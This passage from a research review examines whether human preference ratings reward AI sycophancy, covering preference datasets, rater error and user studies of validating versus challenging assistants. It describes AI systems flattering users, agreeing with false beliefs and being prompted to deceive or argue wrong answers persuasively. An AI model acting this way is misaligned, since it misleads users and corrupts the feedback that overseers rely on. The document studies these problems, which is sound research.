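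The features closest to disagreement had mixed effects. Answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms did better on Reddit, where readers vote on other people's comments, but worse in Community Alignment, where optimistic answers that left out criticism gained 12 points. On Reddit, giving cautionary or corrective advice made no difference (0 points), and answering directly without challenging the premise made almost none (+1).

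Most Reddit voters did not ask the question themselves, so the contrast with Community Alignment fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people favour agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts. The support is weak, though, because Reddit voters have their own tastes and also rewarded slang.

These features can't show whether a criticism was correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, and their features describe the answers without taking the user's prompt into account. An answer with a "critical stance" might correct the user or might just be gloomy. The features also explain HH-RLHF poorly, achieving only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with an average of 67% across the collections.

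Such a feature also does not necessarily show what raters believe. Community Alignment's annotators strongly disliked answers that emphasised environmental sustainability (−34 points), although 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The examples suggest that they disliked being lectured on something the user hadn't raised. People had asked for help with a formal outfit or a first website, and one of the answers lectured them about the environment.

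In the earlier *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) looked for written principles instead. They had an AI model propose explanations for individual choices, such as "select the more polite output", then grouped similar explanations and kept those that best reproduced the original choices. Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five collections and found that 43 of their 50 leading features reliably predicted raters' choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles. The principles also didn't capture Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers over refusals. Neither method revealed a general rule of agreeing with users who are wrong, but neither team specifically looked for one.

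In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and colleagues study social sycophancy, their term for protecting the image that users want to have of themselves. An early version of the paper compares preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice, two-thirds of them from PRISM. Preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation, which is the measure closest to failing to correct someone. On this evidence, raters like to be comforted, which an answer can do while still correcting them.

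The later version of *ELEPHANT* covers four collections of preference data and concludes in its abstract that they reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences *ELEPHANT* found as significant but small.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, gave a model pairs of texts in which a person states an opinion. One text in each pair ends with the letter of the answer that agrees with that person, and the other ends with the letter of the one that doesn't. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two as a "sycophancy direction", then measured how strongly other texts activated it. In the preference data for three families of open models, chosen answers activated it more strongly on average than rejected ones.

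The team also scored the example conversations that developers use earlier in training, when the model learns to imitate given answers. In two of the three families, preference data scored no higher than these examples. Stanford's collection of Reddit votes scored lower than both. Developers now often use AI models to produce preference labels too, so this comparison is better evidence about what models learn from than about human raters.

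The direction may also reflect warmth. The highest-scoring datasets tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad" and to describe named people, while drier, more factual ones scored low. On 20 prompts containing misguided beliefs, pushing models along the direction raised the sycophancy score from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 in one model family, but only from 27.2 to 28 in another.

### Doubts about the graders and the raters

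Nearly all these studies depend on an AI model to decide what counts as agreement. To check theirs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other AI models regrade Arena and HH-RLHF pairs. They compared the grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.52 on whether an answer agreed inappropriately, and from only 0.29 to 0.41 on which answer in a pair was more agreeable.

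The graders agreed more on the overall direction than on individual verdicts. All three found a positive agreeability gap in all three collections, from about 7 to 11 points in HH-RLHF and Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But the team did not report this check for the win rates of answers that agreed inappropriately, which matter more here.

Random grading errors would hide part of a real bias by mixing in pairs where neither answer was at fault, while consistent errors could make a bias appear where there is none. The main grader agreed with the majority of three of the paper's authors on 275 of 299 answers. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and the authors didn't. These were about 15% of the answers the grader flagged.

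If 15% of the flagged answers in Arena were actually fine, and those won 74% of the time, as rightly agreeable answers did there, the rest would have won only about 52% of the time instead of 55%. The same correction barely changes the 58% in HH-RLHF. Arena's apparent preference for wrong agreement is therefore sensitive to labeling errors, while the one in HH-RLHF would need a different explanation.

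The most obvious alternative explanation is that agreeable answers win because they are better in other ways. Arena's two answers usually come from different models, and the model that agrees more may also write better or format its answers more clearly. Movva and colleagues found that headings, lists and bold text alone raise an answer's win rate on Arena by 19 points. The Meta comparison does not adjust for such differences. But if stronger models correct users more often and win for unrelated reasons, the true preference for agreement would be larger than the tables suggest.

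Some raters may not have a stable preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between people who answer without having a view and people who form one on the spot from whatever stands out. The political scientist Philip Converse found the first pattern in opinion surveys in 1964. Many people who were asked the same question months apart gave almost random answers. A rater who doesn't know whether antibiotics help with colds could easily do either, and might choose the friendlier reply because friendliness is easy to see.

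Inconsistent raters can shift overall results as well as add noise that averages out. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a collection of judgements about how harmful prompts are. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Judging harm is different from choosing between a correction and an agreeing reply, and the researchers think comparisons with a clear difference in quality are probably more stable. Still, a group of careless raters with a shared habit could produce or hide a lean as small as the 5 or 8 points in the Meta tables.

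None of the three collections in the Meta study records whether the rater believed the user's claim. Arena's users probably believed most of the claims they typed, but some may have been testing the models with trick questions. The 58% and 55% figures therefore don't show whether raters didn't know the right answer or knew it and preferred something else.

Community Alignment records who its annotators are, and Movva and colleagues used this to see whose preferences differed. Reactions to sustainability and to cultural or spiritual reflections varied with annotators' politics, as one would expect if people judge answers partly by their own values. But the largest disagreement between individuals was about layout, with most preferring lists and an estimated 18% preferring paragraphs.

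## Can raters recognise correct answers beyond their knowledge?

Researchers can learn more from experiments than from stored labels about why a rater picks a wrong answer. They can write both answers themselves, so they know which is correct, and choose claims that raters have little personal stake in, such as the claim that ships vanish in the Bermuda Triangle. A rater who picks the wrong answer about such a claim probably isn't protecting their pride.

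### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2023. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a truthfulness test for AI models and a podcast that debunks health fads. They generated the rest with GPT-4, and one of the researchers checked them. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One reply corrects the user and explains the mistake, while the other agrees with the user. To make the second reply convincing, the team prompted a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 replies and kept the one that a reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling).

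Five crowdworkers judged each pair, making 1,330 choices. They saw only the prompt and the two replies, and were told to pick the better one without looking anything up. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, an Anthropic model, how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the claims that climate change is a hoax and that sound can travel through a vacuum, while the hardest includes the claims that the sun is yellow when viewed from space and that waking a sleepwalker is dangerous. Workers usually preferred the correction, but both they and the reward model for Claude 2 did so less reliably at higher levels.

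The experiment made the raters' job unusually hard. Only the agreeing reply was selected from thousands of drafts, so it was probably more persuasive than an ordinary wrong answer. Some of the "misconceptions" may also be true, as Sharma and colleagues admit. The hardest level includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a careful reader could defend, but a rater who sided with the user would count as mistaken. Doubtful items like this are probably more common at the hardest levels, because Claude 2 presumably gave true claims a higher probability, and they would exaggerate the drop.

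The experiment also defines difficulty in an odd way, as how plausible a model rated the false claim rather than how hard the correction is to follow. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so roughly the first six levels consist of such claims. Most people can follow an explanation that the sun looks white from space, but a worker who voted against it may have had no idea what colour the sun is, or may have been sure that it is yellow. The experiment shows that plausible falsehoods win more votes, but it doesn't separate ignorance from a contrary belief.

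Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, come closer to separating them because they measured people's confidence before presenting any argument. Psychology students chose between two answers to each of 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They got about half right. Then they discussed five of the questions by text with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the second experiment, the 128 students never learned which answers were correct, and most raters don't either.

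The first conversation was about a question that the student had answered very confidently. Across the first two experiments, 84% of students switched to the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them and was right, and 57% did when it disagreed and was wrong. The last conversation was about a question on which the student was especially unsure, with an average confidence of just over 20%. On that question, students were not detectably more likely to accept a true claim than a false one. In the first experiment, the assistant persuaded 82% of students with false claims and 76% with true ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The second experiment found no significant difference either.

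Without feedback, experience didn't help much. An assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations won the last argument 89% of the time, compared with 90% for one that had always been right.

The 84% counts against the idea that people generally resist unwelcome answers. Those students were confidently wrong, an assistant told them so, and most changed their answers. But they had little reason to defend a view about a physics puzzle, and changing an answer is a different task from choosing between two replies. Jones and colleagues also didn't plan the comparison of first conversations in advance, so it deserves a little less trust than their main tests.

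If the results for unsure students carried over to side-by-side choices, true and false replies would each win about half the time. A reward model trained on those choices would learn nothing about which reply was true, but it wouldn't learn to prefer false ones either.

Even people who know the right answer can be persuaded to abandon it. In a third experiment, the assistant argued against a correct answer that students had given and were, on average, 95% sure of. Among students who got no feedback, it talked 38% out of the right answer if it had been correct in the earlier conversations, and 48% if it had been wrong. A one-line hint with no reasons persuaded only 19% and 16%, respectively. Much of the effect seems to come from plausible reasons, which a model can also give for a false answer.

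### Mistakes that raters could have caught

Two other studies from 2023 suggest that raters miss errors even when spotting them takes little expertise. The models in these studies are long out of date, but raters may still miss such errors.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some had poor spelling or grammar, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, compared the answers in pairs. So did 20 people who weren't specialists in the subjects, but whom Wu and Aji call experts because each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country.

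Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with 400 points equal to a lead of ln 10, or about 2.30. When they asked about accuracy alone, short correct answers scored 963 with crowdworkers and short answers with several major errors scored 955, a lead of only 0.05. With experts, the scores were 1,040 and 787, a lead of 1.46. The table shows the correct answer's expected share of wins, calculated from these and other ratings in the study.

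| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors, overall quality | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors, overall quality | 42% | 69% |
| Short correct answer against short answer with major errors, accuracy only | 51% | 81% |

Crowdworkers preferred a long answer full of mistakes to a short correct one, even though they should have known enough to spot the mistakes. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a supposed combination of flute-playing and yoga. The gap between crowdworkers and experts probably has more to do with how carefully they worked than with how much they knew. The crowdworkers probably didn't notice the errors, since they did no better when asked only about accuracy. The experts' figures are rough because they come from a sample of only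 200 pairs.

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined whether wording affects how many errors raters notice. They gave several models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the three authors carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

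| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported errors in ordinary answers about a fifth as often as the authors did, and in assertive answers less than a tenth as often. They had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the difference. The authors' percentages rest on about 50 to 60 answers in each style, so they would typically vary by about five points by chance. That could explain the gap for cautious answers, but not the other gaps. The authors also knew what they were looking for, which may have made them stricter.

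Even the errors that workers did notice had little effect on an answer's score. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues compared these error reports with other workers' scores for overall quality and found that a factual error lowered the score far less than a refusal to answer did.

### What expertise adds

Ideally, researchers would have laypeople and specialists rate the same answers to questions with a settled solution. Recent studies have done parts of this.

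*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares expert and lay ratings of AI emotional support, where there is no single correct answer. Raters judged three qualities, labelled Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. Two experts agreed fairly well on Soothe and Reframe (0.80 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect) but less on Endorse (0.40). Pairs of lay raters agreed much less, at 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 on a similar scale, and were also least consistent on Endorse. But the average lay rating matched the average expert rating better than you would expect from the lay raters' low agreement with each other, at 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41. Much of their disagreement was apparently noise that averaging removed.

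For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five people with advanced degrees, and no lay raters, to judge long AI-written reports on research questions, mostly in computer science. In the near-expert condition, annotators chose questions close to their own field. In the deep-expert condition, they wrote their own questions about topics they knew very well. Near-experts' overall preferences matched an AI grader's scores in 65% of 60 pairs, compared with 57% of 75 pairs for deep experts.

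Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI grader can imitate a near-expert's ratings but doesn't capture what a deep expert sees. They may be right, but with so few pairs, a gap of eight percentage points could easily be due to chance. The deep experts also rated answers to their own questions, which may have changed how they judged. Agreement with an AI grader also doesn't show that a rater was correct.

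In a follow-up that is more informative about deference, the team showed annotators the AI grader's reasons on passages where they had disagreed with it about relevance. Annotators kept their own verdict 15% to 17% of the time in both conditions. Near-experts were more likely to adopt the grader's verdict, while deep experts more often called the disagreement a matter of opinion. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that students were easiest to persuade when they were least sure.

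Raters can miss errors even when they know enough to find them. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), business professionals reviewed data analyses by an AI and struggled to find serious flaws. The researchers had warned them that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to look for mistakes and paid them for any they found. Finding many of the flaws required only knowledge of the business, or no special knowledge. The researchers attributed the difficulty to the unfamiliar technical setting, which made it hard for people to use what they knew.

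Raters may also rely more on how an answer is written as the material gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of increasingly demanding tasks. Evaluators relied increasingly on fluency and structure, so wrong answers passed as credible if they were well written. They also tended to blur criteria such as correctness and relevance. The researchers changed the scoring method along with the tasks, so it is hard to say how much of the shift came from difficulty.

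*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) offers anecdotal evidence from real conversations. It fact-checked 50 of them and found 12 responses that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Most of the conversations weren't about facts, which limits how often users can misjudge factual accuracy.

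Raters seem to do reasonably well when they have the relevant material in front of them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared pairs of answers with the supporting context on screen. They preferred one answer in 57 of 96 comparisons, and in 41 of those 57 (72%) it was the one an AI grader had scored as more correct. No group compared answers without the context, so the study can't show how much the context helped.

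### Whether difficulty itself costs an answer votes

Failing to recognise a correct answer and disliking it for being difficult should have different effects on the votes. Suppose a share k of raters recognise the correct answer and choose it. The rest go by something else, such as style, and choose the correct answer with probability s. Then

P(correct answer wins) = k + (1 − k)s

If the raters who don't recognise the correct answer simply guess, s is 50%, and the correct answer gets at least half the votes however few raters recognise it. When 20% recognise it, it gets 60%. It can lose only if something about it puts off the raters who can't judge it. If only 30% of them choose it, its share falls from 60% to 44%.

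If raters only had trouble telling which explanation was true, they would rate the correct one, that penicillin attacks bacterial cell walls, about the same as, or slightly above, the false one, that viruses are too small for the drug to catch. They would rate the correct one lower only if its difficulty also put them off.

A well-known poetry study seems to show that people dislike difficulty. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, had ChatGPT imitate ten famous poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. In one experiment, 696 people rated five of the imitations and five real poems. The imitations scored about one point higher for overall quality on a seven-point scale, and every imitation scored higher than every real poem. People gave lower scores to poems they believed an AI had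 written, so respect for machines can't explain the result.

Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts prefer poems they can easily understand and mistake complexity for incoherence. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by making the same poem easier or harder to understand. The real poems and the imitations also differed in other ways. In the larger collection from which the ten poems came, 89% of the imitations rhymed throughout, compared with 40% of the real poems, and readers may just like rhyme.

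Poems also have no correct answer. Davis (2024) titled a paper on the imitations *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, but a reader who enjoys a simple rhyming poem hasn't got a fact wrong.

Studies of ordinary prose give less evidence that raters penalise difficulty. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that AI-written texts were harder to read than human ones, but that readability did not correlate significantly with people's ratings of text quality. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, complex language led to slightly higher ratings, perhaps because raters took long words as a sign of expertise. But a model can use long words to express a simple idea, so neither result settles how people rate ideas that are themselves hard to follow.

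Li, Chen and Demartini (2026), in *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making*, gave people information about general topics and about topics that required some knowledge of chemistry. People were less likely to change their opinions on the chemistry topics. They may have discounted information they couldn't follow, which would support the idea that raters penalise answers beyond their knowledge, or they may simply have learned less from it. By contrast, the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave way to the assistant most readily when they were unsure. Those students were working on short puzzles, and the assistant could explain its reasoning and answer objections.

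Some of the business professionals also seemed uninterested in how an analysis worked and preferred charts with practical conclusions. If raters of AI answers feel the same way, they could prefer a wrong answer with a clear recommendation to a correct one that dwells on method. But this preference is about presentation, and a correct answer can also include a chart.

People sometimes accept answers they find hard to judge. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers about research papers. They were less accurate and less confident when an answer combined information from across a paper than when it gave a single fact. AI-generated supporting information made them accept more of the complex answers and judge those answers less accurately. If raters tend to accept complex answers, they may accept wrong ones as readily as correct ones.

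Raters who dislike hedging could end up penalising correct answers to hard questions, since those answers often have to admit some doubt. HH-RLHF's raters disliked answers that hedged or deflected, and the cautious answers in the study by Hosking and colleagues got the worst quality ratings of any style. But those cautious answers came from models told to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", and the refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 24%. In reply to a question about how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and described making regular gin instead. Raters had good reason to dislike that reply, but they might react quite differently to an answer that identified exactly which part of the evidence for a treatment was weak.

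Direct tests with factual answers are scarce. Such a test would need an easy and a demanding version of the same correct answer, matched versions of a wrong answer, and a measure of how well the raters know the subject. None of the studies above has all of these. So far, there is good evidence that raters often fail to recognise correct answers, through carelessness as well as ignorance, but only weak evidence that they mark answers down for being difficult. When raters can't tell which answer is right, their choice can depend on how confident each answer sounds and how long it is. They might therefore prefer the cell-wall explanation if it sounds authoritative, but reject it if it hedges and the other answer sounds certain.

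## How people rate an assistant that disagrees with them

Most raters in the experiments above judged answers to questions they had no personal stake in. Other researchers have had people talk with an assistant about their own opinions, quarrels or decisions and then rate it. This approach is fairly new. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier ways of testing models for sycophancy and found that none measured how people perceive it.

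Many of these conversations are about questions with no settled answer, such as whether a four-day working week is a good idea. Low ratings in those conversations show that people dislike being disagreed with. Fewer studies test how people rate an assistant that is right when it disagrees with them.

### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four assistants from one model, GPT-5.4-mini, by changing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that set how a model behaves. They instructed the "objective" version to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position unless the user gave a real reason to change it. The "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed the user first and raised concerns gently. They instructed the "hard-sycophantic" version never to say the user was wrong. The baseline had no special instructions.

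Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human users. All did about equally well on general knowledge questions. They then asked each version questions from TruthfulQA, a set that invites common misconceptions, and repeatedly challenged its answers. The hard-sycophantic version ended up with the right answer only 8.7% of the time.

Next, 200 people each talked with one version, chosen at random, about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They averaged 3.4 exchanges per conversation. After each conversation, people rated their agreement with statements such as "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully" on a five-point scale. The last two columns below show how many points higher each of the other versions scored than the objective version, after statistical adjustment.

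| Version | Accuracy, general knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the baseline. They still gave it average ratings of about 3.7 for respect, satisfaction and trust, above the midpoint of 3.

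Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of the three measures. Naveed and Fain point out that the baseline was already quite sycophantic. On one set of questions where agreeing half the time would be neutral, it agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one. The scale may also have left little room for improvement, because the baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction.

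Naveed and Fain call the mismatch an accuracy-approval gap, but they interpret it cautiously. They measured accuracy on test questions and approval in conversations about policy, so nobody in the study picked a wrong answer over a right one. The prompts also changed the assistants' manner. The objective version had instructions to skip unnecessary praise and be brief, while both sycophantic versions had instructions to be warm. People may have rated the objective version lower for disagreeing, for being curt, or for both.

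The question about respect is also the least informative of the three for this purpose, because people were rating how the assistant treated their viewpoint, and even a polite challenge could reasonably lower that score. The lower trust scores matter more because people were rating the assistant's information and reasoning.

These ratings didn't match how the conversations affected people's opinions. People changed their opinion rating in 36% to 39% of discussions, depending on the version. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% with the baseline, although the overall evidence for a difference in confidence was borderline after correction for multiple tests. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those who got feedback from the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared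 with 7 to 9 for the others, but an AI grader found no clear difference in the quality of the final emails.

### Quarrels and politics

People probably care more about approval when they have fallen out with someone than when they are discussing plastic packaging. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an assistant over eight rounds. Some talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the rest to one instructed to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. Those who talked to the approving assistant rated its quality 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it more and rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher.

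A rough calculation makes the 0.46-point difference comparable with preference labels. The margin of error reported by Cheng and colleagues implies that ratings within each group had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If you picked one person at random from each group, the approving assistant would have the higher rating about 59% of the time, which is a lead of 0.37 on the Bradley-Terry scale. However, no one in this experiment compared the two assistants, and people who see both might have a stronger or weaker preference.

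In two other experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. Reddit readers had judged each writer in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants read a reply that either approved of what the writer did or agreed with the Reddit readers. They rated the approving reply 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other.

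The disapproving replies in these two experiments are closer to correct but unwelcome answers, because there was an outside verdict for them to match, although that verdict was one online community's moral judgement rather than a fact. The participants were imagining somebody else's quarrel, much as a paid rater imagines a customer's situation, yet they favoured approval at least as much as the people discussing their own quarrels. This counts slightly against the idea that only people with a real stake reward agreement. But the participants were told to answer from the writer's perspective, which an ordinary rater might not do.

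All three experiments compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and say that people often read "neutral" replies as approval. In the live conversations, the disapproving assistant also condemned people's behaviour whatever they had done. Some of these people had presumably behaved quite well, so they had good reason to give it a low rating.

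After talking to the approving assistant in the live conversations, people also rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. Among participants who wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

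Results are similar for politics. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. The topics included gun rights and abortion, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. People consistently preferred chatbots that validated their views over ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the validating ones more. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. The validating chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the challenging ones did the reverse.

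The perception of bias helps explain the low ratings. A person who thinks a chatbot is biased has a reason other than hurt feelings to mark it down. Abortion has no settled answer that could show whether that judgement is wrong. But if the same person judged an assistant biased for saying that antibiotics don't work on colds, the low rating would rest on a factual mistake, even if the person wanted a fair assistant.

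How people rate an assistant is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people rated a reply 0.64 points lower for quality when they thought an AI had written it instead of a person, but the reply affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result among 2,610 people who all talked to the same sycophantic assistant, some of whom saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. Labels changed how people saw the assistant but not how much it influenced them.

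### More agreement than usual

The largest study of ordinary decisions found no demand for extra sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and forecasting a company's earnings. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an assistant modelled on ordinary ChatGPT, or talked to one with extra instructions to help them feel confident in their leaning. Everyone did some tasks under each condition.

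The ordinary assistant supported the person's leaning in 62% of the arguments it raised, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one. After deciding, people rated the assistant and said whether they wanted the same one for a future task. For a random 1% of people, that choice determined which assistant they got. The more sycophantic assistant scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment, both on a five-point scale. People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, from an average of 65%, though that difference could be chance.

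These effects are tiny, and with more than 10,000 conversations the ratings are precise enough to rule out any meaningful average gain from extra sycophancy in these tasks. The ratings averaged about 3.5 out of 5, so there was room for higher ratings if people had preferred the extra sycophancy. People rated GPT-5.2, the newer of the two underlying models, 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o, so overall quality apparently mattered more to them than the added validation.

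Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may provide about as much validation as users want. They don't conclude that people dislike sycophancy, because their ordinary assistant was already sycophantic. They didn't test an assistant that agreed less than usual, so their result is compatible with the low ratings for Naveed and Fain's objective version.

People who began by leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to the ordinary assistant than when they decided alone. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction about its effect, 82% had expected it to push people further apart. People who talked to it were also somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The more sycophantic assistant had no clear effect on the gap between people.

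People's ratings may rise as an assistant moves from opposing them to agreeing about as much as ordinary models do, and then level off. Most of the evidence so far fits this, but a study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, does not. They had 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then pick the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 273 people (54.6%).

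The published test statistic implies that the neutral and challenging assistants were chosen 125 and 102 times, but not which was chosen more. If the third option doesn't affect how people choose between any two, the sycophantic assistant would beat one of them about 69% of the time and the other about 73%, which are leads of 0.78 and 0.98 on the Bradley-Terry scale. So people clearly preferred it to the neutral assistant too, and the gap between the neutral and challenging assistants could be due to chance. The sycophantic assistant's lead in this study seems to come more from people liking validation than from their disliking disagreement.

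One explanation for the conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann is that a "neutral" model may differ from an ordinary one. Ordinary models already agree with users a good deal, so a properly neutral one could agree less than people are used to.

The results probably also depend on which question people answered. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best, and they also tended to call it the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann asked directly about usefulness. But the question can't be the whole explanation, because people in Conlon and Schwardmann's study didn't enjoy the more sycophantic assistant more either. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people also rated approving answers higher for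 quality.

Participants' stakes also differed. In 24 of Conlon and Schwardmann's 30 tasks, decisions could affect real payments, so an assistant that encouraged a bad idea might cost someone money. Their participants were also defending a leaning they had formed a minute earlier, which is easier to give up than a view on abortion or the belief that they had treated a friend fairly. When participants could say which tasks they most wanted AI help with, they chose those with a correct answer more often and moral ones less often. The main ratings combine all 30 tasks, only seven of which have a correct answer, so they don't show whether participants penalised sycophancy more on those seven.

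### Is it the disagreement or the tone?

The best test so far suggests that a kinder tone isn't enough to overcome people's objections to an assistant that disagrees with them, at least in personal quarrels. In one of the Reddit experiments, described in a 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied the style of the reply separately from its verdict. They had GPT-4o rewrite its approving replies to give the opposite verdict in the same style, and then rewrite all the replies in the tone of a close friend without changing the content.

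People rated approving replies as higher quality than disapproving ones, and a friendly tone made no significant difference to that preference. Tone did modestly affect how much they trusted the assistant's morals. But all the disapproving replies told people they were in the wrong, and the experiment didn't include gentler disagreement, such as asking how the other person might see things.

Too much warmth can also count against an assistant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read other people's conversations with chatbots and describe the chatbot's behaviour. The descriptions fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement. People who saw more excitement in a chatbot tended to view it favourably, while those who saw more obsequiousness tended to view it unfavourably.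 Uncritical agreement had no consistent link with how favourably people viewed the chatbot. These are correlations, and people who like a chatbot for other reasons may be quicker to see excitement in it.

Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026) studied attitudes to self-driving cars. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, it found that agreement without flattery increased people's trust in the AI. Together with the negative reactions to obsequiousness, this suggests that agreement can improve an assistant's ratings without flattery, and that flattery may cancel some of the benefit.

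Rathje and colleagues attribute people's enjoyment of sycophantic chatbots to validation, and the hardening of their political attitudes to one-sided facts. If that is right, an assistant might be able to acknowledge someone's feelings, give them facts from both sides and still get good ratings. The advice requests in *ELEPHANT* also suggest this, since preferred answers were more comforting but no more likely to accept the user's account of the situation. But in the Reddit experiment, disapproving replies scored lower than approving ones even when they were warm. Perhaps acknowledging feelings is enough to get good ratings for a balanced answer but not for a disapproving one.

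The next step for the antibiotics example would be to compare two corrections with the same facts. One would say flatly that the plan is wrong, and the other would first sympathise about the cold and explain why the mistake is common. If people who believe antibiotics treat colds rated the sympathetic correction as highly as an equally warm endorsement of antibiotics, they probably objected to the flat correction's manner. If they still rated the sympathetic correction lower, they either didn't believe it or disliked its content.

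### What people say they want

In an international survey described in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Naveed and Fain contrast this with their own finding that people were less satisfied with the assistant that was most accurate under pressure.

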